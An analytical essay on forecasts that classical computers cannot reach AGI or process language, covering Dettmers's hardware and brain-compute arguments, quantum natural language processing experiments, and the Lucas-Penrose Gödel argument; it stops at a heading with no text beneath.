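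So in 2015 he expected classical computers to get there eventually, if engineers kept overcoming the obstacles. He expected transistors to shrink to a handful of atoms from around 2025, and the cost of a chip factory was about $9 billion and rising by 7 to 10 per cent a year. He mentioned quantum physics in the post only as a problem, because electrons in very small circuits can tunnel to places where they shouldn't be.

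Dettmers called the objection that good software might need far less computation than the brain "rather arrogant", given how little anyone knows about how the brain learns. He argued that evolution must have optimised brains thoroughly because they need so much energy. But evolution optimised them to save calories, using living cells that had to fit inside a skull. A brain could be very efficient in that sense and still take an enormous number of arithmetic operations to imitate on a chip.

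He also discussed a comparison he associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that birds fly in a very complicated way but an aeroplane needs only a wing and moving air. He agreed that there was some truth in this and that nobody would have to copy every detail of the brain. He thought the real question was which details could be left out, but he didn't answer it in the post.

### Why he turned to quantum computers

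*Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020) collected LessWrong users' probability distributions for when human-level AGI would arrive. Users posted these that summer, just after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, which several participants mentioned. A mixture of their forecasts, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047. Dettmers, by then a PhD student at the University of Washington and a visiting researcher at Facebook, disagreed with nearly everyone, writing that "AGI will be physically impossible with classical computers". He said his opinion had not changed since 2015, although that year he had still given dates for classical machines.

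His comment is short, but it contains a full argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence depends on computing power. Energy intake limits it in mammals, and he saw the same pattern in the growing amounts of computation that AI systems used.
2. Engineers cannot build structures smaller than atoms.
3. A chip can shed only a certain amount of heat per unit of area.
4. The smaller the structures that manufacturers print, the more likely defects become.
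5. Light travels only so far in a second, so distant parts of a machine have to wait for each other.
6. The speed of SRAM, the fast memory built into chips, grows less than in proportion to its size.
7. Chips will hit all these limits within a couple of years. About two orders of magnitude of extra capability (a factor of 100) are realistic before then.
8. Adding more chips does not solve the problem, because a cluster above a certain size loses processing power.
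9. Neural networks that spread better over many chips will bring another one or two orders of magnitude.
10. Human-level intelligence needs much more than all this.

The eighth step matters most because without it, the limits on a single chip would make AGI expensive but not impossible, since a rich enough developer could buy more chips. When many graphics chips (GPUs) train one network, they must keep exchanging their results, and the traffic grows with every chip. Dettmers, who had worked on this problem, reported that doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time. He expected some relief from "mixtures of experts", networks in which only a few parts process any given input. He also expected a huge boost from chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, but thought they would still fall well short.

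The speed of light does not stop a machine from matching the brain's pace, which weakens the light-speed premise. Another participant in the thread pointed out that a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, and that light covers about 1,500 kilometres in that time. A computer as large as the moon could therefore pass signals between its parts as quickly as neurons do, though he admitted that nobody would build one. A chip running at a billion cycles per second would go through five million cycles in those 5 milliseconds, so the program would need other useful work to run while the signal travelled. He thought suitable algorithms could manage that as long as enough data kept flowing. He also listed denser types of memory, stacked chips and optical connections as ways round the other bottlenecks, and considered it plausible that a huge national project could build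 models ten million times larger than GPT-3 within 15 years.

The arithmetic is also a problem. Two orders of magnitude from chips and one or two from better networks make a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The fastest supercomputer of 2020, Fugaku, did about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so that much improvement would bring it to between 4 × 10^20 and 4 × 10^21, a range that includes his own estimate for the brain, 10^21. His claim of "physically impossible" therefore depends on two further claims from 2015, that the brain really needs far more than 10^21 and that supercomputers run deep learning at far below their advertised speed. Either could be true, but he didn't say how large the effects were, so it is hard to tell how far short he thought classical machines would fall.

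Dettmers turned to quantum computers because he had ruled out everything else. When a reader asked whether the brain was a quantum computer, he replied that as far as he knew it does not use quantum computing, at least not in a way that would bring much computational benefit. He thought the brain was special for its density, or how much computation it packs into a small space on about 20 watts. A silicon copy, he argued, would overheat. Even if superconductors solved that, he saw no way to manufacture it, since factories could barely stack a few layers of memory without ruining too many chips. Growing a brain biologically would require understanding it protein by protein, and he doubted that instruments could ever measure so many tiny, tightly packed parts.

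The remaining option was a quantum computer, whose power might grow fast enough to make density irrelevant. He cited Neven's law, a conjecture that quantum computers gain on classical ones at a doubly exponential rate. Exponential growth might run 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, while doubly exponential growth would run 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. A technology that improves this way can look useless for years and then overtake the alternatives within two or three years.

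He thought that whether this helps AI depends on quantum error correction, in which engineers combine many unreliable qubits into one reliable qubit. If the overhead grows exponentially, it cancels much of the gain. Quantum computers would then be interesting for chemistry but "useless for AI", presumably because a useful simulation of a molecule needs far fewer reliable qubits than a large neural network would. If the overhead grows more slowly, he expected quantum computers to overtake classical ones in 2035 and to be unbelievably more powerful by 2037. He did not show how he calculated those years. He also said that the data available in 2020 pointed to exponential overhead.

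The probability in his forecast peaks between 2035 and 2037 and then drops to zero, because he expected that people would never build AGI if quantum computers did not work out. A friend persuaded him to move the remaining probability to after 2100, which on the graph also stood for "never".

He acknowledged gaps even in the good case, including that nobody knew what quantum algorithms for AI would look like. This gap is bigger than his wording suggests, because without a suitable algorithm, no growth in the number of qubits can supply the 10^21 operations per second that he thought silicon couldn't.

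The other gap was data, since a quantum computer might process data faster than anyone could supply it. Dettmers thought quantum computers might bring excellent language processing but still not AGI, because training on text takes much less data than training on images and video. The company Cambridge Quantum, which made its own forecast that year, argued instead that language suits quantum computers because of its structure.

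### The standard for AGI

Much of the disagreement in the thread came from different definitions of AGI. Dettmers set a strict standard, under which an AGI should not make "silly" mistakes and should respond to any problem as reasonably as a competent human would. He said that if AGI could make stupid mistakes and only had to solve problems better than humans on average, he would be "pretty much in line with Ethan's predictions".

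Ethan was Ethan Perez, another participant in the thread, with whom he had discussed the subject. Perez defined AGI roughly as a single model that can see, talk, act and reason. He gave a 25 per cent chance that developers would get there by scaling up and combining existing methods, most likely between 2024 and 2037, with a median of 2029. He reached this figure by multiplying the chances of three steps:

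- a language model with human-level ability (3/4)
- adding vision (2/3)
- adding the ability to act, for example by navigating web pages (1/2)

He assigned the remaining 75 per cent to the case where AGI needs new breakthroughs, with 60 points spread evenly over the century and 15 after 2100.

Perez said that he had mostly taken his views on hardware limits from Dettmers. He thought developers could make language models about 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 before bandwidth became a serious problem, and gain another factor of 100 from better designs. Although the two had much the same picture of the hardware, Dettmers's forecast was "never, without quantum computers" and Perez's was "quite possibly by 2029". Dettmers attributed the difference largely to how they treated mistakes.

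Perez expected the first step, human-level language ability on ordinary hardware, within 1.5 to 4.5 years. Dettmers broadly accepted that timetable under the looser definition, so he did not think language needed quantum computers. He thought they were needed for an AI that never does anything stupid. He did not explain why more computing power would produce such an AI, or say how many silly mistakes would disqualify a system, though competent humans make some too.

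### Is the brain estimate right?

The most detailed criticism of the 10^21 figure is in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* (Byrnes, 2021). Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who was then starting to study neuroscience, recommended the 2015 post but thought its central multiplication was wrong.

Under the formula, a computer pairs every synapse on a neuron with every branch of every dendrite on that neuron and does a calculation for each pair. But a synapse usually isn't on the branch it's paired with, or even on the same dendrite. Byrnes argued that a sensible program would process each synapse once, then add up the effects branch by branch and pass on a summary. With 10,000 synapses and 250 branches, that program would do one calculation per synapse and one per branch, or 10,250 in total, instead of 2.5 million.

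He objected to the treatment of time for a similar reason. The formula combines each of the last five time steps at the synapse with each of the last five at the branch, which multiplies the work by 25. A simulation can instead store the neuron's current state and update it at every step, which Byrnes thought would reduce the factor to about 1. He cut the estimate roughly another tenfold because most synapses have received no signal in the last few hundred milliseconds and so need little computation. Altogether, he judged the figure to be about 50,000 times too high.

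He asked readers not to divide 10^21 by 50,000 and call the result his estimate, since he was only arguing against one number. He deferred to Carlsmith for an estimate. He also admitted that he had never simulated a neuron. In a note from December 2025, he withdrew his support for many details in the opening part of his post but said he was more confident than ever in this criticism.

Carlsmith's work supports him on the last point. If 200 per second is a firing rate, it is at least 200 times the average Carlsmith used. Byrnes read the figure more charitably, as the number of times per second a simulation updates each neuron, and dealt with the rarity of spikes separately.

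Dettmers could still say that his formula leaves out genes, proteins and much else. Byrnes answered that building an AI inspired by the brain is much easier than understanding the brain, so engineers would not have to reproduce all that biology. He described this as a clash of intuitions rather than a rigorous argument, which seems fair. He also agreed that brain-like algorithms needed a lot of computing power by ordinary standards. One model of human vision ran on 512 processor nodes for about a day to learn from roughly 1,000 clips of eight frames each. He considered it an open question whether that would still be a lot of computing power for a large technology company in 2030 or 2040.

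Dettmers's comments on LessWrong do not include a reply to him.

A reader of Byrnes's post raised a more basic objection, much like Carlsmith's point about the old bridge. The computation needed to copy the brain is an upper limit on what AI could need, but proving that classical computers are inadequate requires a lower limit. Programmers often find shortcuts, such as using a Fourier transform to compute a convolution (the filtering operation at the centre of the 2015 estimate) much faster than by brute force. The objection would stand even if the brain performed 10^21 operations per second. The reader tried to find a lower limit by asking how well a person could imitate a computer by hand, but the answer was too low to rule anything out.

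### Which parts can be checked

Byrnes deliberately did not address the hardware half of the argument, which later evidence can test most directly. Dettmers predicted that chips would reach their limits within a couple of years, by about 2022, and he returned to the subject in a 2025 essay. Other parts of his case will take longer to test, and a few may never be clearly tested.

| Claim | What would test it |
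|---|---|
| Human-level intelligence takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s | A machine that matched people with less would refute it |
| Chips had about a factor of 100 left in 2020 | Speed, energy use and memory of chips made since then |
| Clusters stop gaining from more chips at some size | How efficiently developers train models on ever larger clusters |
| Quantum computers gain at a doubly exponential rate | The record of successive machines |
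| Error correction costs less than exponentially more as machines grow | Experiments that add qubits and measure the remaining errors |
| Quantum computers overtake classical ones in 2035 | Comparisons on useful tasks in that year |
| Quantum computers can run AI much faster | Someone has to find the algorithm |
| An AGI makes no "silly" mistakes | No agreed test exists |

In the claim about chips, "two orders of magnitude of additional capability" could refer to one chip, a supercomputer or the computing power a dollar buys. These can grow at very different rates, so checking the claim requires choosing one. The claim about clusters is easier to check. If developers keep getting better models by connecting more chips, the maximum useful cluster size is larger than what they have built so far, and the limits on single chips matter less.

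Because he said "never," no amount of waiting can confirm his forecast, but a classical machine that met his strict standard would refute it. A classical machine that beat people on average but still made foolish errors would not refute it, because he had already allowed for that in 2020.

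## The claim that language is suited to quantum computers

Cambridge Quantum's researchers thought a quantum computer was the natural place to run their mathematical model of grammar, because the model has the same structure as the mathematics of interacting quantum systems. They did not base their argument on the brain. This approach is called quantum natural language processing (QNLP).

### How a sentence becomes a calculation

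The model, DisCoCat (short for "distributional compositional categorical"), was first developed to solve a problem unrelated to quantum computers. Programs could already represent a word as a vector, a list of numbers based on which other words appear near it, and find synonyms by comparing vectors. Researchers at Oxford wanted to compute the meaning of a whole sentence from the vectors of its words. Adding the vectors would not work, because "Alice hates Bob" and "Bob hates Alice" would get the same vector.

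Coecke, de Felice and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations for Near-Term Quantum Natural Language Processing*, work through "Alice hates Bob" roughly as follows:

1. "Alice" and "Bob" are nouns, so each is a vector.
2. "Hates" is a tensor, which is a table of numbers that can have more than two directions. It has one direction for the subject, one for the object and one for the resulting sentence.
3. The grammar supplies the wiring. In a notation by the mathematician Joachim Lambek, a transitive verb turns into a sentence once it has a noun on its left and another on its right. In the diagram, one wire therefore joins "Alice" to the subject side of "hates", and another joins "Bob" to the object side.
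4. Each wire is an instruction to multiply the matching numbers at its two ends and add up the results. Only the sentence direction is left over, and the numbers along it are the meaning of the sentence.

As a formula, the number at position s in the sentence's vector is

sentence(s) = Σ_i Σ_j Alice(i) × hates(i, s, j) × Bob(j).

In the simplest version, the sentence's meaning is a single number for how true it is. "Hates" is a table with subjects as rows and objects as columns. The researchers' made-up example has a 1 for the Wicked Queen and Snow White, a 0 for Romeo and Juliet, and 1/3 for Bob and English weather. Swapping subject and object picks out a different entry, so word order matters. Because all sentences are in the same space, a program can measure how close "Alice hates Bob" is to "Alice does not like Bob", even though their grammar differs.

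On a quantum computer, the nouns become states of qubits and the verb becomes a joint state of several qubits. Each wire becomes a measurement that checks whether two qubits are in a particular entangled state. The same kind of diagram describes quantum teleportation, and Bob Coecke recognised it in grammar because he knew it from his work on the foundations of quantum theory.

He and his colleagues write that "there is no deep mystical connection between quantum theory and natural language". In their view, the two share a way of describing how parts interact, which they also find in sensory perception and films. When the model first came out, its inventors avoided mentioning quantum theory so that nobody would think they were claiming such a connection.

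### A verb with 10^24 dimensions

The case for quantum hardware comes from the size of the verb. In practice, according to Coecke and colleagues, a noun's vector can have a thousand numbers or even a million. They assume that a sentence takes up as much room as two nouns. With million-number nouns, the tensor for "hates" then contains

1,000,000^(1+2+1) = 10^24 numbers.

No classical computer can store that many. Even at one byte each, they would fill about 440 million times the memory that the Jülich group had for its 50-qubit simulation. But 80 qubits have about 1.2 × 10^24 amplitudes, so in theory a fairly small quantum computer could store the verb.

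The same researchers also describe a shortcut, in which a program stores only a table of subjects against objects and fills in the sentence direction by copying from the other two. This table has 1,000,000² = 10^12 entries. If each noun is represented by 1,000 numbers instead, it has 10^6 entries and would fit on a phone. The researchers first call the shortcut a possible "hack", then defend it as a feature because a sentence like "Alice hates Bob" does little more than state a relationship between two people. Early classical programs based on the model used this shortcut, which they report greatly outperformed the alternatives of the time on several standard tasks.

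They also reprint an older comparison by Zeng and Coecke, which shows how much depends on the assumed sizes:

| Vocabulary | Classical storage | Quantum storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 verb, nouns of 2,000 numbers | 8 × 10^9 bits | 33 qubits |
| 10,000 verbs, nouns of 2,000 numbers | 8 × 10^13 bits | 47 qubits |
| 10,000 verbs, nouns of 1,000,000 numbers | 8 × 10^22 bits | 73 qubits |

Eight billion bits is one gigabyte, and 8 × 10^13 bits is ten terabytes, so classical storage is too small only when each noun is represented by a million numbers. The qubit figures also measure only storage. Someone would still have to load the numbers into the quantum computer and find a way to get useful answers out.

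Coecke and colleagues call QNLP "quantum-native" and say that language does not naturally fit on classical hardware because "we have adopted a quantum model for language". That reason applies to their model, and it would apply to language itself only if every competent speaker or machine had to combine meanings the way their model does. They compare processing language to simulating quantum systems, which is also hard for classical computers. But unlike a sentence, a molecule is a quantum system whatever model a chemist chooses.

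There is a mathematical reason for their choice of model. Laakkonen, Meichanetzidis and Coecke (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Compositional Text Processing*, cite a theorem that any model with the same abstract structure as Lambek's grammar must combine its spaces in a way analogous to the tensor product, which multiplies their sizes. The theorem does not cover programs that handle grammar in other ways.

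### The forecast of December 2020

Ilyas Khan, Cambridge Quantum's founder and chief executive, made a stronger claim than his researchers. *Quantum computers will create better versions of Alexa and Siri* (Palmer, 2020), an article on the news site Sifted, reported his view that classical computers don't have enough processing power to handle the rules of grammar and recognise word patterns at the same time. He said no classical computer with reasonable resources could do what the company's system did. Two days before the article, the company's researchers had published the shortcut that makes the representation of a verb small enough for a phone to handle.

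Khan expected limited uses of quantum language processing to be possible within three years, by December 2023. The company was in early talks with a medical diagnostics firm about combining an X-ray with a radiologist's spoken description of it. He said everyday conversation of the kind people have with Alexa or Siri would have to wait for larger quantum computers.

The first part is hard to score, since he said only that limited uses "could" begin and did not define them. But in September 2024, nine months after the three years ended, his former researchers were still testing their models on made-up stories at Quantinuum, which Cambridge Quantum had become part of. The part about conversation had no date, but its condition turned out to be wrong, because people now hold long conversations with language models that run entirely on classical chips.

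Palmer's article likened GPT-3 to a very sophisticated autocorrect. Meichanetzidis, Toumi and colleagues were more impressed. In *Grammar-Aware Question-Answering on Quantum Computers* (2020), also from Cambridge Quantum, they wrote that "one dares to claim that humanity is entering Turing-test territory".

### Experiments on quantum hardware

Meichanetzidis and colleagues reported the first QNLP experiment on real quantum computers. They generated 16 sentences from a vocabulary of 6 words and labelled each one true or false by hand. The grammar of a sentence determined how its qubits were connected, and training adjusted the rotations that represented the words. The model had 10 adjustable numbers in one version and 13 in another.

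They trained it on eight sentences and tested it on the other eight, using two IBM machines. The model got four test sentences wrong in one run (an error of 0.5) and three wrong in the other two (0.375). Tossing a coin would get four wrong on average. Their only comparison was with a classical simulation of the same circuits, which behaved in the same way. This was a fair check that the hardware worked, but it could not show any benefit from quantum hardware, because the classical computer had done the same job.

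DisCoCat also has two weaknesses that larger machines would not fix. The first is that each wire requires one particular measurement result, and the program has to discard every run that gives a different one. Laakkonen and colleagues point out that nobody has shown a minimum probability for the required result, so a sentence might take exponentially many runs. The second is that the model covers only single sentences, not longer texts.

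Its successor, DisCoCirc, deals with both. Each person or thing in a story gets a wire that runs through the whole text, and each verb is a gate on the wires of those involved. "Alice hates Bob" changes the states on both wires, and the next sentence about Bob starts from his new state. The sentences join into one long circuit, and no runs need to be thrown away.

Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, tried this on H1-1, a 20-qubit trapped-ion computer made by Quantinuum. The test used stories in which people walk in some direction, turn, follow one another, or go the opposite way from somebody else. The question is always whether two of them are going in the same direction. The researchers used a classical computer to train the gates on stories about up to 8 people, then assembled those gates into circuits for stories about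 up to 30.

In the easier version, where people walk only north or south, the model answered every question correctly in exact simulations of stories with up to 20 people. Its accuracy did not drop significantly on the quantum computer, with stories of up to 30 people. With four directions, accuracy stayed above 80 per cent in the exact simulations.

GPT-4 scored about 50 per cent on stories with up to 20 people, which is no better than guessing. The researchers also trained two classical networks from scratch on the same small dataset: a transformer (the type behind large language models) and an LSTM (an older type). The accuracy of both fell to the level of guessing on stories with 9 to 20 people.

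Duneau and colleagues say that there is "no fair direct comparison" between the quantum and classical results. The quantum model had help that the trained networks did not get. The researchers replaced every name with "person" for the quantum model, so it had one noun to learn, while names made up about 60 per cent of the vocabulary for the classical networks. They also built rules into the quantum model, such as that turning right undoes turning left, and that going the opposite way from someone is the same as following them and then turning around. GPT-4 received the stories in batches of 50 and answered "no" every time on one group of stories, so it may not have been working through them one by one.

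A better baseline would be a few lines of ordinary code. Each person's direction, north or south, takes one bit to store, so a program that reads each sentence and updates the bits can track 30 people with 30 bits of memory. Duneau and colleagues calculate that the computation needed to simulate their circuits exactly grows exponentially with the number of people, but an ordinary program can easily answer the question without simulating the circuits.

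Laakkonen and colleagues prove that, for suitable words and texts, answering questions within their model is as hard as anything a quantum computer can do efficiently, but they say they are not claiming that question answering itself is hard for classical machines. They also admit that anyone who proposes a quantum model has to justify it, because quantum computers are hard to build.

Their justification is that people can understand how the model works, with performance a secondary aim. In the walking experiment, for example, Duneau and colleagues inspected the trained gates and found that "turns around" was slightly off a perfect half-turn, so thirty of them in a row had roughly the effect of one, when an even number should cancel out. An error like that is much harder to find in a large neural network. But they acknowledge that someone could also build a DisCoCirc model from classical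 neural networks, so wanting an interpretable model is not in itself a reason to use qubits.

### Comparisons with small classical networks

Other groups have tested whether grammar-based wiring helps. A common QNLP test set has 100 short artificial sentences, each about either cooking or programming, and the task is to say which. Widdows, Alexander and colleagues (2023), from the quantum computing company IonQ, used a program that ignores grammar and word order and adds up a score for each word. It scored 100 per cent on a quantum computer with 20 usable qubits. A grammar-based quantum model from another group had scored 83.3 per cent with 6 qubits. When Widdows and colleagues limited their own program to 6 qubits, it also dropped to 83 per cent in simulation, so the grammar had made little difference, presumably because a word or two is enough to identify the topic.

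They also tested a different method on real film reviews, in simulation. Its average accuracy was 62 per cent, about the same as a comparable classical method and above the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing. They noted that a fairly simple classical program often still gives better results because it can process much more data.

*Practical Hybrid Quantum Language Models with Observable Readout on Real Hardware* (Balauca, Balauca and Iftene, 2025) probably makes the fairest comparison, because it uses five kinds of classical network with about as many parameters as its quantum ones. All five classical networks scored 100 per cent on the cooking and programming sentences, while DisCoCat scored 79.8 per cent in simulation and 83.3 per cent on hardware.

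They also built two quantum networks that don't use DisCoCat's grammar and trained them to predict the next word, as large language models do. The vocabulary had 24 words, and a typical sentence was "man sees small dog on table". The table gives each model's perplexity on new sentences. Perplexity is roughly the number of words that remain plausible as the next word, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity |
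|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.0 |
| Small classical transformer | 3.47 |
| Quantum recurrent network, simulated | 3.47 |
| The same network, trained in simulation but run on an IBM machine | 3.86 |
| The same design, trained and run on an IBM machine | 4.82 |

The better of the two quantum designs matched a tiny transformer when simulated on a classical computer, but did worse on actual quantum hardware. The simulated result of 3.47 also came from a good run, as the average over five runs was 4.12. Balauca and colleagues see the vocabulary as a fundamental bottleneck, because the number of measurements, or the size of the classical layer that interprets them, has to grow in proportion to the number of words.

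Sun, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum NLP models on Natural Language Inference*, tested models on the harder task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used 100 sentence pairs, 15 of them for testing, and simulated all the quantum circuits. They measured performance by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three answers equal weight. Two quantum models and a transformer without any earlier training all scored 0.232. A model that always gave the same answer would get that score if the answer were right for 8 of the 15 pairs, so all three may have learned nothing useful.

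A third quantum model, in which similar words shared gates, reached 0.467, and a pretrained transformer reached 0.690. On a separate task, one of the quantum models beat the pretrained transformer at rating how closely related two sentences are, with a mean squared error of 0.009 against 0.014, though this test was also very small.

The transformer without pretraining is a weak baseline, because it had 109 million parameters and only 70 pairs to learn from. The pretrained one had already learned from a great deal of other text, so the comparison between the two designs is unfair. It is still fair to count pretraining when comparing what each kind of hardware can do, since the ability to train on huge amounts of text is a large part of what classical hardware offers.

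*Parameter-Efficient Quantum NLP for Paraphrase Detection* (Nausheen, Ahmed and Riaz, 2026) reports the best result for a quantum model. The model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. It was right 75.5 per cent of the time, against 74.5 and 75.0 per cent for the two best classical networks of similar size. Its lead over the 75.0 per cent network was not statistically significant, though it had a clearer lead on F1. All the models used the same inputs, so this was a reasonably fair test of small networks.

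It provides little evidence about quantum language understanding, however. Only 180 of the model's 2,148 trainable parameters belong to the quantum circuit, and a classical computer simulated the circuit's 10 qubits. Before the circuit received any input, a large pretrained classical network had done most of the language processing by turning each sentence into 384 numbers.

Nausheen and colleagues also report that their model is unusually robust on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning because of word order. The model found 98 per cent of the true paraphrases, compared with 82 per cent for a classical network, but its overall accuracy was 45 per cent, below the classical network's 50. Together with its precision, these figures imply that it labelled about 98 per cent of all the pairs as paraphrases, so a program that always answered "yes"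 would do about as well.

### Quantum-like statistics in word meaning

Some researchers separately claim that meaning itself follows quantum-like statistics, whatever machine processes it. An ambiguous word has several possible meanings until the context selects one, a little like a measurement selecting one outcome. DisCoCat can represent this ambiguity with the mathematics of quantum states. Coecke and colleagues represent "queen" as a mixture of meanings such as a monarch, a bee, a chess piece and a rock band, and adding "Freddie Mercury's" removes all of them except the band. The mixture is a matrix of numbers, which an ordinary computer can store and multiply.

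Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2025), in *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*, looked for such statistics with a version of the Bell test, which physicists use on entangled particles. Alice gets one of two questions, A or A′, and Bob gets B or B′. Every answer is +1 or −1. E(A,B) is the average of Alice's answer times Bob's when they get questions A and B, and the test adds up four such averages:

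S = E(A,B) − E(A,B′) + E(A′,B) + E(A′,B′).

If all four answers are fixed in advance, the sum in each trial is A(B − B′) + A′(B + B′). B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The average must therefore lie between −2 and 2. Entangled particles can reach 2√2, or about 2.83.

In this experiment, Alice and Bob were ordinary large language models from several companies, with made-up ages and home towns. They received a sentence containing two ambiguous words, such as "trunk" and "bow", and generated a meaning for each word. Instead of different questions, they were given different roles, for example surgeon or bus driver. Another call to a language model classified their answers as +1 or −1.

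The researchers ran the test eight times, and S was above the classical limit of 2 in four of the runs. The highest value, 2.8, came from a run with only 5 trials, and another run of 5 gave 1.2. The largest run had 200 trials and gave 1.83. Weighted by the number of trials, the eight values average about 1.98, so the evidence for any violation of the limit is weak.

The high values are also odd. Agostino and colleagues describe a procedure in which each role produces one interpretation per trial, and that interpretation is used in both of the role's comparisons. The algebra above would then hold in every trial, and no run could exceed 2. Either the answers changed between comparisons or the calculation differed from the description.

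Even a clear violation would not show a need for quantum hardware, because a language model running on classical chips produced every answer. The Bell test is informative in physics because experimenters can put the particles too far apart for either to affect the other's result in time. Without that separation, a classical program can exceed the quantum limit. If it knows both questions, it can give opposite answers for A and B′ and matching answers for the other three pairs, which makes S equal to 4. Agostino and colleagues acknowledge that in cognition experiments one side's answers often depend on what the other side was asked, and that this could explain the extra correlation.

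They also argue that the possible readings of a complex text multiply so quickly that no system can reliably recover the one its author intended. If so, the limit applies to people and quantum computers as well. They recommend sampling many interpretations and studying how they vary, which classical computers can do.

### Why language models did not need the full tensor

The argument from size would have made a good forecast if a machine had to store the full tensor for "hates" to use the word properly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters for everything it had learned, including its entire vocabulary. The full tensor for this one verb would have nearly six trillion times as many entries.

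A large language model starts with a vector for each word or piece of a word and passes these vectors through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the vectors for "Alice", "hates" and "Bob" take in information from one another. The model uses the same weights for every verb. In the standard design, the amount of computation grows with the number of pairs of words in the text, and the model never has to list an outcome for every combination of a million subject features with a million object features. No one has to label which noun is the subject. The model has to distinguish subject from object to predict text well, because what comes next often depends on who hates whom.

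Coecke and colleagues wrote in 2020 that encoding grammar on classical machines took so many computing resources that standard methods now learned it instead. They presented this as an argument for quantum computers, but the forecast failed because learning the grammar turned out to be good enough. They also conceded that DisCoCat's original way of building a sentence's meaning from its parts was not competitive with systems such as GPT-3.

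The vectors could also have been shorter. The network that Nausheen and colleagues used represents each sentence or word with 384 numbers. At that length, the same formula gives 384⁴, or about 2.2 × 10^10, entries for a verb. An ordinary server could hold that many, though it would be wasteful.

The quantum models don't use the full tensor either. Eighty qubits have room for 10^24 amplitudes, but choosing them all freely would require learning about as many parameters from data. One of the simple designs that Coecke and colleagues propose gives each verb just three angles. All quantum models of this kind therefore assume that verbs are vastly simpler than a general tensor of that size. If so, the size of the general tensor is no reason to expect classical machines to fail. A circuit with few angles can still be hard to simulate, so such circuits could have an advantage on some language task,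 but these experiments have not shown one.

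## The claim that the mind does what no computer can

Cambridge Quantum argued that a classical computer would run out of memory, though one with enough memory could do the job. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, and later Roger Penrose, made a much stronger claim, that no program can do everything a human mind does, however fast the computer and however large its memory. Their evidence comes from mathematics, but Penrose also drew a conclusion about conversation. Summarising his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose (1990) guessed that a computer of the present kind could not properly pass the Turing test, at least in the foreseeable future. He thought a proper test would need far more probing than Turing's five minutes.

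### Lucas's argument

A formal system is a list of axioms and rules of inference, stated so exactly that a computer can check any proof. In 1931 Gödel showed how to write, for any such system F that covers basic arithmetic, a sentence about numbers, called G(F), that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), then G(F) would be false and F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, it cannot prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

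Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this against the view that minds are machines:

1. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. Someone could write these down as axioms and rules, so whatever the machine can assert about arithmetic is a theorem of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce G(F) as a truth.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
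4. So a person can do something that this machine cannot.
5. The same steps work against any machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

One reply is to add G(F) to the machine's axioms. Lucas answered that the improved machine corresponds to a new formal system with its own Gödel sentence. Building in the whole procedure for producing Gödel sentences doesn't help, because that gives yet another system. Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who wins this way beats only one machine, never all of them at once. Lucas thought this missed the point, because he was trying to prove only that no single machine is the same as a mind, not that minds are superior.

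He conceded that machines could simulate any particular piece of mental behaviour and might outdo people in nearly every respect. He even allowed that a sufficiently complicated device might one day answer its own Gödel question correctly, but said that it would then no longer count as a machine. This means that nothing engineers might build could refute his conclusion, but it also makes the conclusion partly a matter of definition.

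### Can people know that they are consistent?

The third step is the weak one. Gödel proved only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G(F) is true, a person has to know that F is consistent. In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a mailing-list post, an AI researcher recalls inventing a dialogue between Penrose and a computer program. The program offers to use any formalisation of arithmetic Penrose likes, as long as Penrose supplies the confidence that it is consistent.

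Mathematicians may not know that even the systems they rely on are consistent. In a commentary printed with Penrose's summary, the logician George Boolos asked how anyone could be sure that no million-page derivation of "0 = 1" will turn up in two hundred years in ZF, the set theory in which one can express almost all of mathematics. He thought mathematicians could hope or believe that ZF is consistent but could not see that it is. Gottlob Frege trusted his own system of logic until June 1902, when a letter from Bertrand Russell showed him that it was contradictory.

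The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to Lucas that people are inconsistent machines, so Gödel's theorem would not apply to them. Lucas replied that an inconsistent formal system can prove anything, whereas people who notice a contradiction withdraw part of what they said. He compared human inconsistencies to the occasional malfunctions of a machine. This seems a fair description of people, but it doesn't establish his third step, because someone who corrects every mistake they find may still have made others. Representing a mathematician who changes their mind also requires a different kind of model. Putnam (1995) pointed out in his review *Shadows of the mind* that some programs can also retract earlier conclusions, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to those programs.

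Penrose's first way round the problem was to consider mathematicians as a community. A valid proof convinces everyone who follows it, so in effect they must all be using the same system. If that system were an algorithm, nobody could know it to be valid, because anyone who did would also know its Gödel sentence to be true. Yet mathematicians reduce each argument to steps that anyone can see are right, rather than accept obscure rules they cannot understand. Penrose thought this came as close to disproving the algorithmic view as one could get without a mathematical proof.

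Putnam pointed out that Penrose had discussed programs simple enough to understand and programs too long to write down, but had overlooked programs that people could write down without understanding. Suppose the program that simulates a mathematician's brain fills a book the size of the New York telephone directory. It could generate exactly the rules that mathematicians consciously rely on, and each rule could be obviously sound, yet nobody could tell this from the code. Large language models are programs of this kind, since anyone with the file can copy every weight, but nobody can tell by inspecting the weights which mathematical statements the model will accept.

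Some critics agreed with Penrose's conclusion but rejected his argument. The logician Solomon Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but wrote in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that the argument did nothing to strengthen that opinion. He listed several technical errors in Penrose's logic and judged that correcting them would leave the case no better or worse. He also recalled that Gödel had been more cautious. In 1951 Gödel concluded from his theorem only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no one can ever solve.

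### Penrose's second argument

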